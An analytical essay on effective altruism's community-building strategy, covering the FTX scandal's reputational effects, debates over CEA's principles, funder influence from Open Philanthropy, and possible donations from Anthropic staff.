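Jeyapragasan, who favoured AI safety groups, had expected the scandals to put students at top universities off EA much more than they did. Most of these students saw the collapse of FTX as an example of cryptocurrency being crazy or fake. He also wrote that, in a Rethink Priorities survey, only 20% of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX.

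The source of that number is unclear. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, which summarised Rethink Priorities' surveys in the same month, June 2023, doesn't contain it. The summary reports that of the 233 students interviewed between November 2022 and February 2023 who had encountered EA, only 13 (5.6%) brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. About 99% of Americans who knew of EA did not mention FTX.

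These figures count only people who mentioned FTX without prompting, and more would presumably have said yes if asked whether they had heard of it. The summary compares people who knew of both EA and FTX with people who knew only of EA, so Rethink Priorities must have counted those who knew of both, and the 20% may come from that count. The 20% could also be a mistake. The summary gives the 13 students as 1.1% of everyone interviewed, which implies about 1,180 interviews, and 233 is about 20% of that. But the summary originally said 18 students and was corrected to 13 after publication, so the total is uncertain.

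Neither the 20% nor the 5.6% measures what people thought of EA. A student who thought less of EA because of FTX could still answer that they first heard of EA from a friend. One commenter suggested asking people directly whether they had concerns or negative opinions about EA.

In surveys of the public, people who knew of EA still viewed it positively after the collapse, perhaps more so than before. But those who also knew of FTX rated EA about 1.5 standard deviations lower than those who didn't. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who knew of both would rate EA lower than about 93% of those who knew only of EA. The estimate is very uncertain, and people who follow the news closely enough to know of both may have had other reasons to dislike EA. Still, it suggests that FTX could seriously damage EA's reputation among the few people who connected the two.

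Few Americans knew of EA, even after FTX collapsed. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), Rethink Priorities estimated that about 3% of American adults knew of it, or 1% on a stricter test, and found no sign of a dramatic rise after FTX. In early 2025, after Bankman-Fried's trial and sentencing, it surveyed about 5,600 adults. 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but Rethink Priorities judged that only 1–2% really had.

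The people AI safety groups most want to recruit, however, are more likely than the average adult to know of EA, and so to connect it with FTX. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports polling from before the collapse in which 7.9% of students at the top 50 universities seemed to know of EA, or 4.1% on a stricter test. On the looser test, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree seemed to know of EA, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school.

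None of the surveys in the June summary covered machine learning researchers or technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. A commenter guessed that these groups, who often know of EA without belonging to it, might think much worse of it than its members or the general public do. One of the summary's writers agreed that surveying them would help AI safety projects decide how to present themselves. The summary also repeats a rumour that FTX had alarmed people in policy more than most, but its writers had no data on this.

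The evidence from campuses is less worrying. When CEA asked university organisers in May 2023 how worried they were about their group's image, their average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect, though one thought that might change in the autumn. Organisers who had already quit might have answered differently.

### Were the recruiters more upset than the recruits?

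The scandals hurt morale inside the movement. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities asked members how satisfied they were with EA before and after FTX's collapse. Of the 951 who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied afterwards, 53% were equally satisfied, and 4% were more satisfied. Average satisfaction fell by between half a point and a point, to about 7.5 out of 10. A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* pointed out that this is a large drop on a scale where active members rarely choose anything below 7.

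More than 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. The survey also found that 38% were less likely to associate with EA because of the crisis, a result the summary left out.

This suggests that the scandals could also have helped AI safety groups by making organisers embarrassed by EA. An embarrassed organiser may prefer to run an AI safety group even if none of the students walking past the stall has heard of FTX. People inside the movement had spent months reading and arguing about the scandal, which would also explain why Jeyapragasan found students less bothered than he had expected.

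Data on what people did are more worrying than the campus surveys. CEA's dashboard shows that EA's newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month over most of the following year. New pledges at Giving What We Can, which asks people to promise part of their income to charity, fell by about 70%. 80,000 Hours' figures, however, showed no large effect. FTX had also paid for outreach, and publicity for a book by MacAskill had attracted unusual interest in the summer of 2022, so the declines show that EA became worse at attracting people, but not how much of this was due to its reputation.

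### Did the damage spread to AI safety?

Robinson (2024), who defends the principles-first approach in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, lists the spread of reputational damage among the drawbacks of a closely connected community. He says a scandal involving someone in AI safety, for example, could make animal welfare campaigners less credible, but he doesn't say how often this happens.

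The little evidence about donors points the other way. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* includes impressions from people raising money for organisations within Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours. A couple of major donors had become more cautious about funding EA movement-building, a few were giving more to make up for the lost FTX money, and most had not changed. The best guess was that the scandal had hardly affected fundraising for particular causes and had mildly or moderately affected fundraising for EA community building, apart from the loss of FTX's own donations.

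If that is right, donors could distinguish the movement from the problems it works on. This supports raising money for AI safety under its own name, but it also suggests that AI safety organisations had less to fear from their links with EA than some of them thought. Jeyapragasan observed that AI alignment was getting much favourable attention while EA's reputation was suffering. Professors and politicians took an interest despite the FTX scandal, though AI alignment might have got even more attention without its connection to EA.

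### Would a separate name help?

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, shows that a separate name does not always stop people from seeing a group as part of EA. Elmore, who came to this work through EA's principles, wrote under Robinson's post that PauseAI is not an EA organisation. It welcomes anyone who wants a pause, including artists who feel robbed and people who fear losing their jobs. Another commenter was extremely surprised, because people promoted PauseAI on the EA Forum, its founder had a background in EA, and it pursued one of the movement's central goals. If a Forum reader thought PauseAI was part of EA, a hostile journalist could easily think so too.

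Elmore answered that PauseAI is a coalition whose members don't have to share EA's principles. A third commenter saw a political advantage in this, because most voters who want to slow AI down are worried about things like jobs, and opponents could dismiss the campaign as a fake grassroots movement if EA seemed to be behind it.

A separate name is most convincing when the people are different too. One commenter estimated that perhaps three-quarters of those entering AI safety in Australia and New Zealand did not come from EA, and a group of such people can truthfully say it is not an EA group. A student society run by former EA organisers with money from an EA funder has a weaker claim to be separate. If it concealed the connection and someone found out, the concealment could do more harm than the connection itself.

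*The soul of EA is in trouble* objects that some people in AI safety had gone from not mentioning EA to disparaging it. It argues that informed listeners know many worries about AI developed within EA, so anyone who treats EA with contempt also discredits the parts of AI safety that came from it. The essay accepts that AI safety organisations need not advertise where their ideas came from, because labels carry associations that make alliances harder.

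This turns the reputational argument against some of the people who use it. If a low opinion of EA spreads to AI safety, then AI safety organisations should avoid making that opinion worse. The objection applies only to listeners who know that EA and AI safety are connected, and the essayist doesn't show that any of them came to think worse of AI safety. It also isn't a reason to keep quiet about real failings, because someone who thinks EA's leaders handled FTX badly can say so without sneering at the movement.

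The essayist suspects that a wish to cut ties with the past after FTX was one reason for the move towards AI safety, and a less admirable one than the progress of AI. Distance from EA may also change what an organisation does. An organisation that wants to look respectable may choose safer, more ordinary questions, intending to use its influence on existential risk later. A commenter described three ways in which this could go wrong:

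- The organisation always sees more influence to gain and never gets round to using it.
- New staff from outside EA gradually change the organisation's values, and those who care most about existential risk leave.
- People follow status. Within EA they earn it by reducing existential risk, but elsewhere they earn it by building better products or taking up whatever issue is in the news.

The commenter guessed that the pursuit of status was the most common of these, but didn't think AI safety should avoid the wider world. An AI safety group could guard against the danger by periodically checking whether its projects still address the risks it was set up to reduce.

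### Can AI controversies hurt EA?

Controversies over AI can also damage EA's reputation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some of the board members who removed him had links to EA, and many people in the technology industry blamed the movement. The following year, EA-linked groups supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it after a bitter fight.

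In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill says EA became controversial partly because of FTX, the left's dislike of the movement's ties to billionaires, the technology industry's reaction to Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI, and the right's reaction to SB 1047. He doesn't measure the harm. Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey came after both the firing and SB 1047 and still found that very few Americans knew what EA was, so any damage was probably concentrated in technology and politics, the circles that AI safety organisations most need to persuade.

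A supporter of EA groups could therefore want AI safety to have its own name to protect EA. Someone who uses an EA group to recruit for malaria charities gains nothing from a dispute about who should run OpenAI. Jeyapragasan made a similar but smaller point that an AI safety group's unusual spending reflects less on EA if the group doesn't act in the name of altruism. But separate student groups give EA only limited protection while EA's own conferences spend so much time on existential risk.

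### Was the name worth defending?

EAIF's leaders used FTX to argue for more investment in EA. Parikh and Zhang conceded that the movement's reputation had deservedly suffered, but thought the damage was less severe than it might seem. They believed that fighting for EA then could make it much more likely to thrive in the long run. They also feared that central EA organisations would each turn to direct work on specific problems, even if they would collectively have preferred more support for principles-first EA.

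They thought EA had caused some of the damage itself. In their view, it had been a "beacon" that helped thoughtful, sincere and selfless people find one another, but then it focused on recruitment and neglected the culture that had attracted them. This criticism does not depend on FTX. A student who suspects that the organiser mainly wants to fill AI safety jobs may leave even if EA has an excellent reputation.

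They did not say when the change happened or how they could tell, and they acknowledged that a movement more focused on recruitment might do more good. They also left open whether EA could still be such a beacon after FTX. One of the hypothetical applications they would have funded was an $11,000 project to repeat a large study of EA's brand and see whether attitudes had changed since November 2022.

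Gledhill, of CEA's groups team, linked FTX to the case for a field in which EA members are only a large minority. After the collapse, people asked whether members trusted one another too readily. Gledhill noted that venture capitalists had also lost money on FTX, so a less trusting community might have been fooled too. Gledhill still thought that more outsiders would improve some of EA's decisions.

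The FTX scandal gave supporters of EA groups a reason to welcome AI safety groups that recruit people from outside EA. But these newcomers reduce misplaced trust only if they can question important decisions. They will not protect the movement from a dishonest donor if the same few friends still decide whose money to accept.

### Should the principles include integrity?

The scandal also raised the question of whether Bankman-Fried had broken EA's principles or followed them. In *A personal statement on FTX* (November 2022), MacAskill wrote that the community had emphasised honesty and integrity for years, and that if people at FTX had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". *FTX, EA principles, and the longtermist EA community*, an essay published soon afterwards, doubted that anyone could say this so plainly, because the community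 had left important parts of its principles unsettled. It suggested that longtermists should instead define themselves by the moral and intellectual virtues they try to live up to.

When Robinson set out CEA's four principles in 2024, integrity was not one of them. He explained in a footnote that he considered integrity extremely important, but less particular to EA than those four, because many other communities would also claim it.

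Patrick Gruban objected that the principles left out the "collaborative spirit" included on another EA website that CEA had created. That spirit required honesty, integrity and compassion, and rejected the idea that the ends justify the means. Without it, he argued, a group could work out without bias how to help others most and then pay for it through massive fraud. Another critic thought the importance of integrity was one of the lessons of FTX, and complained that Robinson's strategy did nothing to reward people who upheld the principles or hold to account those who broke them.

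Gruban's example is hard to answer using the four principles alone. Someone who steals a billion dollars to buy malaria nets may care about scale, treat distant strangers impartially and think carefully about tradeoffs. The remaining principle, scout mindset, prohibits deceiving yourself more clearly than it prohibits deceiving customers.

A list meant only to distinguish EA from other movements can leave integrity out. But CEA also considers how well applicants to EA Global put its principles into practice, and for that purpose it matters little whether other communities value honesty too. Robinson could have kept his four distinctive principles and added a sentence about the standards of conduct that CEA expects from everyone.

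The commenter who had compared the principles to "applause lights" also wanted to add transparency to the list. Much of the criticism after FTX, and after the purchase of a mansion near Oxford for events, had been about leaders who did not explain their decisions. The commenter repeated the point when leillustrations (2024) asked Forum users for their own lists in *What do you view as core EA principles?* Another user there wanted to replace scout mindset with honesty, reasoning from evidence and testing ideas, because people can sincerely look for the truth and still use terrible methods.

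Robinson replied that transparency is a means to EA's goals, not a goal in itself. GiveWell, which recommends charities, needs to publish its reasoning so that donors can trust it, but openness could harm private political negotiations or reveal dangerous information about biology. He agreed that CEA should communicate more. The critic answered that most EA charities don't do such sensitive work and that CEA could explain its ordinary decisions without breaking confidences.

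CEA has since acted on a standard that is not among the four principles. Manifund, which funds charitable projects, hired a former colleague of Bankman-Fried who had been convicted over the fraud, for a role with influence over money. Robinson objected that people have to earn back the trust of a community they have harmed. He said CEA would not give Manifund a platform, such as a recruitment booth at its events, for the foreseeable future. He had led Effective Ventures in the United States through the FTX crisis, and wrote that public and community trust had taken years to rebuild even in part. He was disappointed with the decision itself as well as its effect on CEA's work, so his objection was about integrity as much as reputation.

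### MacAskill's case against worrying about the brand

By 2025 MacAskill thought EA had become too concerned with its image. He called this a "PR mentality", meaning a habit of asking what would be good for EA's brand instead of which ideas are true, important and underappreciated. He did not claim to know what leaders should have done just after FTX collapsed, but he thought this mentality had lasted too long.

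He thought it had failed even as public relations. After a couple of years of talk about improving the brand, he saw mainly a decline in online discussion and a growing belief that EA's time had passed. He also thought it stopped people from looking for the truth. He believes some projects do far more good than others, so someone who chooses a slightly wrong focus to avoid criticism could do only a tenth as much good.

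MacAskill added that EA will be controversial whatever it does, because it promotes unpopular ideas and already has critics on the left, on the right and in the technology industry. Further controversy should therefore do less harm than it once would have, which leaves people freer to say what they think.

That is more plausible in Silicon Valley, where many people already have an opinion of EA, than on most campuses, where students may be hearing of it for the first time and a bad impression could still put them off. MacAskill's account of the decline in online discussion is also incomplete, because activity on the EA Forum stopped growing when FTX collapsed, before years of caution about the brand could have had much effect.

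MacAskill's criticism applies to both kinds of recruiter. One may call a group "AI safety" mainly to avoid questions about Bankman-Fried, while another may play down an EA group's interest in AI to avoid seeming strange. An organiser who took his advice would choose the group's subject for better reasons and tell students about its connections with EA, including the embarrassing ones.

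## Can outreach be principles-first when its main funder favours AI safety?

In 2024 most of CEA's money came from one Open Philanthropy team that worked on global catastrophic risks, mainly those from emerging technologies. Zach Robinson said so in the post that committed CEA to a principles-first approach. Open Philanthropy said the team mainly found and supported people who were, or might become, useful partners, critics and grantees. The team was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Between 2016 and 2023 it granted more than $70 million to CEA and more than $25 million to 80,000 Hours.

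In one scenario for CEA's 2024 budget, Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risks team would pay 80% of the costs. On CEA's lowest estimate of $28.2 million, other funders would have to provide about $5.6 million. Another Open Philanthropy team funded EA work to advance global health and wellbeing, and it had paid for a CEA summit on effective giving. But a CEA employee explained that the catastrophic-risks team was willing to pay more for talent. CEA's dependence on that team therefore partly reflected how much each team would pay for a recruit.

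### From the grant to the student

Robinson described two constraints that come with this money. The first is what the donor intended. Robinson said he would probably feel it was wrong to spend the team's grant on a conference purely about animal welfare. The second is that CEA has to show progress on measures its funders care about to get further grants. He wrote that CEA cares about existential risk and also has an incentive to care about it.

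Some of the money goes quite directly to student groups. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* records a £240,000 grant (about $323,000) from the catastrophic-risks team in September 2024 for CEA's Groups team, which funds and advises local EA groups.

How a funder measures success could influence outreach. Suppose one university group leads ten people to change careers, two towards AI safety and eight towards global health and animal welfare. Another leads five people to change careers, four of them towards AI safety. By EA's principles, the first group may well have done more good, but a funder that counts people working on catastrophic risks would rate the second twice as highly. If later grants follow that count, organisers will learn that moving people into AI safety wins funding, even if nobody tells them to promote it.

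Robinson did not list the measures that CEA's funder used, so the actual grants may not work like this. Still, Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of career influences left out anyone an EA group had turned towards malaria research.

Conferences offer a clearer case. According to *Update on cause area focus working group*, CEA explored holding a 2024 conference on existential risk partly because Open Philanthropy prompted it to. The funder could evidently influence the programme, but CEA did not treat its wishes as permanently binding and dropped the theme after one year.

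Other influences are slower and harder to see. A commenter under Robinson's post argued that what CEA can raise money for affects who wants to work there, and that those staff then decide which experts to consult. Robinson had cited the views of staff, funders and experts as separate considerations. If the funder helped shape the other two, agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. Robinson, a former Open Philanthropy employee, also thanked Rose and Snowden, who worked there, for helping refine the post.

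Robinson worried about an echo chamber in the wider EA community as well as among the Meta Coordination Forum's guests. If EA organisations put on events and pay for jobs mainly in certain causes, people who favour those causes will find it easier to stay involved, and a survey of active members will then seem to confirm the organisations' priorities. The commenter who had raised the question with him agreed, but thought active members were still a less narrowly selected group than CEA's staff, donors and chosen experts.

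Donors can reinforce the pattern too. As EA groups concentrate on catastrophic risks, people who want to help animals or the global poor have less reason to fund those groups, which then depend more on their existing funder.

None of this proves that money caused CEA's emphasis on AI. People who care about scale could reach the same priorities without a funder's influence, but CEA would find it hard to tell the two explanations apart from the inside.

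### Who defers to whom?

In 2023, CEA tried to measure deference in an anonymous survey that accompanied its main survey of people invited to the Meta Coordination Forum. Respondents rated how much their organisations' priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the same question about CEA.

Only 23 of the 45 people invited to take the survey answered. The average for Open Philanthropy would have been 2.7 if the other 22 had all chosen 1, and 5.7 if they had all chosen 7. The large gap between the two funders of student groups is more informative than either funder's average alone, since presumably the same people answered both questions.

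A charity may defer to Open Philanthropy because it needs the money or because it respects the research behind the grants, and the question did not separate these reasons. The guest list also included people who worked for Open Philanthropy and CEA, and the question about their own employer makes little sense for them. But three people in the main survey listed relying too much on Open Philanthropy, or doing too little to find other funders, among the mistakes they feared EA was making. The low score for CEA suggests that a principles-first CEA would not make other organisations principles-first by its example alone.

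### Team or customers?

Robinson explained that CEA would not simply copy its members' priorities because he saw the community as "CEA's team, not its customers". He argued that CEA exists to improve the world, and that satisfying members is often a means to that goal but not the goal itself. This is a fair reply to someone who wants members to vote on how much conference time each cause gets, but it leaves members unsure whom CEA answers to, if not to them.

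The critic who had called CEA's principles "applause lights" thought the phrase sounded like a way of avoiding criticism. CEA's events, groups and forum look like services to members, even if members mostly don't pay. People judge GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, by how well it serves them. The critic wanted people to judge CEA by how well it equips its members to do good.

Another commenter added that four of CEA's five programmes work by serving members. CEA does this for the world's sake, but the members are still its customers, just as a shop's customers are still customers even though the shop serves them to make a profit. The commenter suspected that CEA wanted neither to direct members as a manager directs a team nor to be responsible for keeping them happy.

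A former CEA employee replied that the organisation is the Centre for Effective Altruism, not the "Center for Effective Altruists". Unlike a club for senior citizens, it exists to advance an idea, not to help its members. Someone who worked on the EA Forum gave the example of CEA's 2023 redesign of the site. Existing users mostly complained, but new users overwhelmingly liked the design when the team interviewed them. If CEA had followed existing users' wishes, it might have left the site harder for newcomers to use.

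The best argument on the members' side came from a commenter who had helped to found the EA Global conferences. The commenter argued that CEA owes much of its influence to people who see it as the community's representative and let it coordinate them on the understanding that it will act on their behalf. If CEA used that influence to fill every EA group with AI material, it would be using trust that members had given it for another purpose, even if the funder approved.

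Someone else in the discussion thought this applied more to some programmes than to others. People who dislike EA Global can organise another conference, but most universities have only enough interested students for one EA group, so supporting that group leaves no room for an alternative. On this view, CEA owes the community the most care in its work with student groups, where many newcomers first encounter EA.

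One commenter compared CEA with an imaginary Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from people interested only in cardiology. The centre hires cardiologists, steers students towards careers in cardiology and devotes one of its flagship conferences to the subject. The commenter didn't object to any of that, but thought the centre should change its name and make clear that it doesn't speak for medicine as a whole.

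The comparison with a medical school is a little unfair to CEA, because medicine needs many specialities and nobody expects a medical school to work out which is best. A centre that had compared every disease and found heart disease the most neglected could honestly spend most of its time on it. But outsiders would want to know whether the centre could have reached a different conclusion without losing its funding. CEA has the same problem as long as a team with a fixed interest in catastrophic risks provides most of its funding.

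### Is the question really open?

Most of the 2023 working group thought that much EA outreach understated its existential-risk motives. A reader of *Update on cause area focus working group* passed on a related complaint that university groups could push AI safety, intentionally or not, as clearly the most important cause, perhaps enough to damage members' reasoning. The reader didn't say how many groups did this, so the comment doesn't show that the practice was common.

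An organiser can hope that students will choose AI safety without misleading them, just as a vegetarian can run a fair seminar on whether to eat meat. But an organiser can also let students discuss every cause and then help only those who reach one conclusion. Two students might finish the same introductory course, after which the one who chooses AI safety gets a mentor, a free retreat and introductions to employers, while the one who chooses malaria gets a reading list. The discussion may have been fair, but the second student should have known about this difference in support before signing up. The difference could easily arise without bad intent, because more people are offering to pay for AI retreats.

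Koehler defended 80,000 Hours by arguing that anyone could read its ranking of problems and the reasons for it. A page of recommended careers also linked to that ranking, and Koehler rarely met people who were mistaken about which problems the organisation thought most pressing. One member of the working group had opposed asking 80,000 Hours to be more explicit because they thought its views were already clear to anyone who looked.

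Koehler also saw reasons not to write the site only for people who already cared about existential risk. There were few of them, and many other people could use its career advice. Opening with existential risk might even mislead readers, because 80,000 Hours ranked these risks first because of the evidence and was willing to change its mind. Even so, 80,000 Hours later added statements about its views to the front page, the "about us" and "start here" pages, and the introduction to the career guide. In 2025 it made AI its explicit focus.

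The defence works better for a website than for a student group. A reader can look up how 80,000 Hours ranks causes, but a first-year student at a stall can't look up what the organiser hopes for. The organiser can fix this in a minute at the first meeting by saying who pays for the group, which cause the organiser favours, and how much help members can expect if they choose another one. If they can expect much less, the group should probably describe itself as an AI safety group.

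The commenter who proposed that nobody should judge organisers by the causes their members choose also wanted other protections. CEA would tell newcomers early on when it emphasised a cause for practical reasons, such as a funder's wishes. The community would also identify the institutions everyone depends on and publish rules to keep them principles-first.

These rules are sensible, but they are hard for a funder with a particular mission to follow. A team whose job is to reduce catastrophic risks has good reason to count the people who go into that work. If it stopped counting them, it would be paying for something other than its mission. A separate budget would fit the rules better. Five of the eight working group members supported the idea of an Open Philanthropy programme for EA as a principle in its own right, two opposed it and one was neutral.

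A reader of the group's report objected that a funder was leading a discussion about the movement's future at all, and would have preferred CEA or a wider forum to lead it. But the same funder supplied most of CEA's money, so moving the discussion to CEA would have made less difference than it seems.

### Have other donors arrived?

EAIF made the clearest attempt at independence when it separated from Open Philanthropy in 2023. *EA Funds organisational update* reports that over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of the budgets of EAIF and the Long-Term Future Fund and had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. The chairs of both funds had also joined Open Philanthropy's longtermist community growth team.

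Open Philanthropy employees then left EAIF's leadership, and for six months Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. EAIF needed only $1.75 million from other donors to collect the full amount, so two-thirds of the combined total would still have come from Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds organisational update* also predicted that independence would mean spending more time on fundraising and rejecting some promising applications.

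CEA has since acquired EA Funds, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. EAIF is therefore further from Open Philanthropy's successor than it once was, but closer to CEA. An organiser whom CEA turns down can still apply to EAIF, but EAIF is now part of CEA.

CEA's goals for 2025–26 included finding more sources of money and strengthening its independence, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of its strategy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been gathering donors too. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. That was more than double the previous year's figure. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* reports that Coefficient Giving's separate budget for careers and effective giving rose from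 about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026.

More donors do not necessarily mean more independent decisions. If ten people give through Coefficient Giving and its staff choose the grants, an EA group still has to persuade the same staff. A single donor who chose their own grants would give the group more independence.

People also disagree about how far EA's money as a whole favours AI. In November 2026 Robinson told the news agency AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis of any cause but that global health and development has for many years received much more money (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). Two weeks later, Jacobin's critical essay *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) pointed out that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million (58%) went to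 long-term and existential risks and about $150 million (18%) to global health and development.

Both figures can be right, because Robinson was describing the whole movement over many years and Jacobin was describing one funder in one year. Neither figure shows who pays for outreach, and spending a billion dollars on bed nets does not make a student group less dependent on funders who care about AI.

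### Money from Anthropic

The largest potential change comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half its staff take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each one pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, the staff pledges were worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion. A thousandth of the staff pledges would give CEA about $23 million, almost three-quarters of its 2023 budget.

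Little of this money can reach an EA group soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants later and have no minimum annual payout. The seven co-founders have separately said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes notes that these pledges are not legally binding and that most of the founders' shares may stay locked up for longer. Some giving may have started earlier, since Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

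The donors may not all favour AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on global poverty and wild animals are preparing for gifts. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo expects some of the money to go to causes that conventional philanthropy overlooks. If these donors also paid for EA groups, an organiser whose members chose animal welfare could report that to funders who value it.

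Many of the new donors work on AI and know EA through people who do. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Three of them were recruiters. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which new donors may also go to for advice, since it invites gifts from people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has asked for more AI safety funders who could correct its blind spots, but donors can't do that if they let its staff decide where their money goes.

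Anthropic money would also bring a bias that Open Philanthropy's did not have to the same degree. Donors whose wealth consists of Anthropic shares have a financial interest in the company's success, and may also believe that AI safety matters most. A commenter quoted by Transformer expected such donors to be reluctant "to bite the hand that feeds them". The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes a circle in which EA sent people into AI companies, the companies made them rich, and their money now flows back to EA organisations, including some that assess those companies.

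The danger for a student group is that it might welcome a talk on alignment research at Anthropic but hesitate to invite PauseAI, which wants the company to stop. Members could then hear a lot about AI safety without hearing the case against working for an AI company. Open Philanthropy's money had some of this conflict of interest, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

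CEA's ties to Anthropic make openness more important. A list of Anthropic's links with EA, copied by Longterm Wiki, includes Robinson as a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company. Membership doesn't show that he favours Anthropic, and the trust's purpose is to oversee the company. But if CEA took large gifts from Anthropic staff while its chief executive sat on the trust, students would have good reason to ask how CEA handled the conflict of interest.

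The new money is likely to make EA groups less dependent on Coefficient Giving but not much less inclined towards AI, unless some donors deliberately fund outreach that leaves the choice of cause open. They have ways to do this. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* suggested expanding EA Funds' overworked teams to handle the influx. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* reports that Rethink Priorities has started a fund that pools donations and divides them among causes. A donor could also give CEA's Groups team several years of funding on the condition that members' choice of cause doesn't affect which groups get support.

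## What did the organisations decide between 2023 and 2026?

Open Philanthropy moved first. In 2023 its longtermist community-building team expected to give a larger share of its field-building money to particular longtermist causes and a smaller share to EA, though it still planned to spend meaningfully on EA and had not decided how large the shift would be. According to *Update on cause area focus working group*, the change was already under way independently of the eight leaders' meetings that spring.

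A smaller share does not necessarily mean less money. If a funder spends $20 million a year, half of it on EA, and later spends $40 million, 30% of it on EA, the EA budget rises from $10 million to $12 million. Open Philanthropy gave no figures, so people who ran EA groups could not tell whether to expect a cut. One reader of the update asked leaders to change course slowly, because people plan projects months or years ahead and many in the movement already felt insecure in their jobs.

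### The 2024 Bay Area conference

That autumn CEA's events team announced that its February 2024 EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area would cover only global catastrophic risks, mainly AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and work that helps reduce them, such as policy. The working group had recommended a trial of this kind. The events team cited its main funder's priorities and noted that CEA had never raised much from donors interested in farm animals or global health. Most of the team also leaned towards catastrophic risks. Past Bay Area conferences had drawn so many AI safety people that attendees from other fields found few colleagues there. With an explicit theme, they would at least know this in advance.

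The team kept the EA name because a new brand seemed like too much work for a trial. It also doubted that a "GCRs Global" would attract people who would not come to an EA Global, since few people outside EA treated global catastrophic risks (GCRs) as a single field. It thought a conference on AI safety alone would attract more outsiders, but its staff were not AI experts and would have needed a partner to run one.

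Someone who ran another community-building organisation called the announcement "quite corrosive" to the aim of a broad EA, and objected most to using the EA Global name for an event that left out much of the movement. An animal advocate wanted CEA to go further and mostly replace EA Globals with smaller, specialised events. In the advocate's experience, people at EA Global stuck to their own cause, so CEA was in effect running three or four barely related conferences in one building, at $1,500 to $2,500 per person. If that is typical, it weakens Robinson's argument that people from different causes learn from one another when CEA brings them together. The advocate suggested checking this with a question in the post-conference survey.

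The events team was also considering a general conference on the American east coast. It leaned towards Boston over Washington, partly because some people working in Washington feared that an EA conference there would draw unwanted attention to their work. The team had not yet decided how serious this concern was.

EA Global (2024) reported that 820 people attended the themed Bay Area event and 184 answered the feedback survey. Of those respondents, 37% found it more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable. The other 20% had never been to a standard one. Excluding them, about 46% found the themed event more valuable and 11% found it less valuable. Respondents made about nine new connections each, down from 11.5 at the previous year's Bay Area event, though attendees held more one-to-one meetings. Some complained that AI crowded out the other risks.

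About 90% of respondents thought they would probably have come without the theme. *Announcing EA Global 2025* (Harling, 2024) gave this as one of CEA's two reasons for dropping the theme. The other was the decision to focus on principles-first community building. The following month, a local organiser asked in *EAGs are back to being a cause area buffet?* (Haupt, 2025) whether members who worked on global health or animals should apply again. Robinson replied that they should, and that no planned EA Global had a cause focus.

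The 90% figure shows that the theme attracted few of the respondents, but it doesn't measure whether the theme made a difference to them once they arrived. The survey results on that question favoured keeping the theme. The survey also missed anyone who stayed away because of the theme. CEA's commitment to principles therefore explains the decision better than the attendance figures do.

### CEA's choice of direction

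When CEA searched for a new chief executive, its board and search committee were open to other strategic directions. CEA's 2025–26 strategy lists alternatives that Robinson rejected, including winding the organisation down, breaking it up, renaming it and turning it into an AI organisation. The strategy does not record how seriously the board had considered each of these, but a different chief executive could presumably have chosen one of them.

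When Robinson recommitted CEA to principles in August 2024, he argued that organisations such as CEA, 80,000 Hours and, to some extent, Open Philanthropy should try a variety of approaches between them. He did not claim that teaching principles was clearly better than building particular fields. "Both should exist, and I'm focusing on the latter," he wrote of cause-specific and principles-first work. On this reasoning, the case for CEA to do something else grows stronger as other organisations move more money and staff into AI safety. Robinson also thought that people who cared only about making AI safe would be less able to deal with other problems it might create, such as the treatment of sentient machines.

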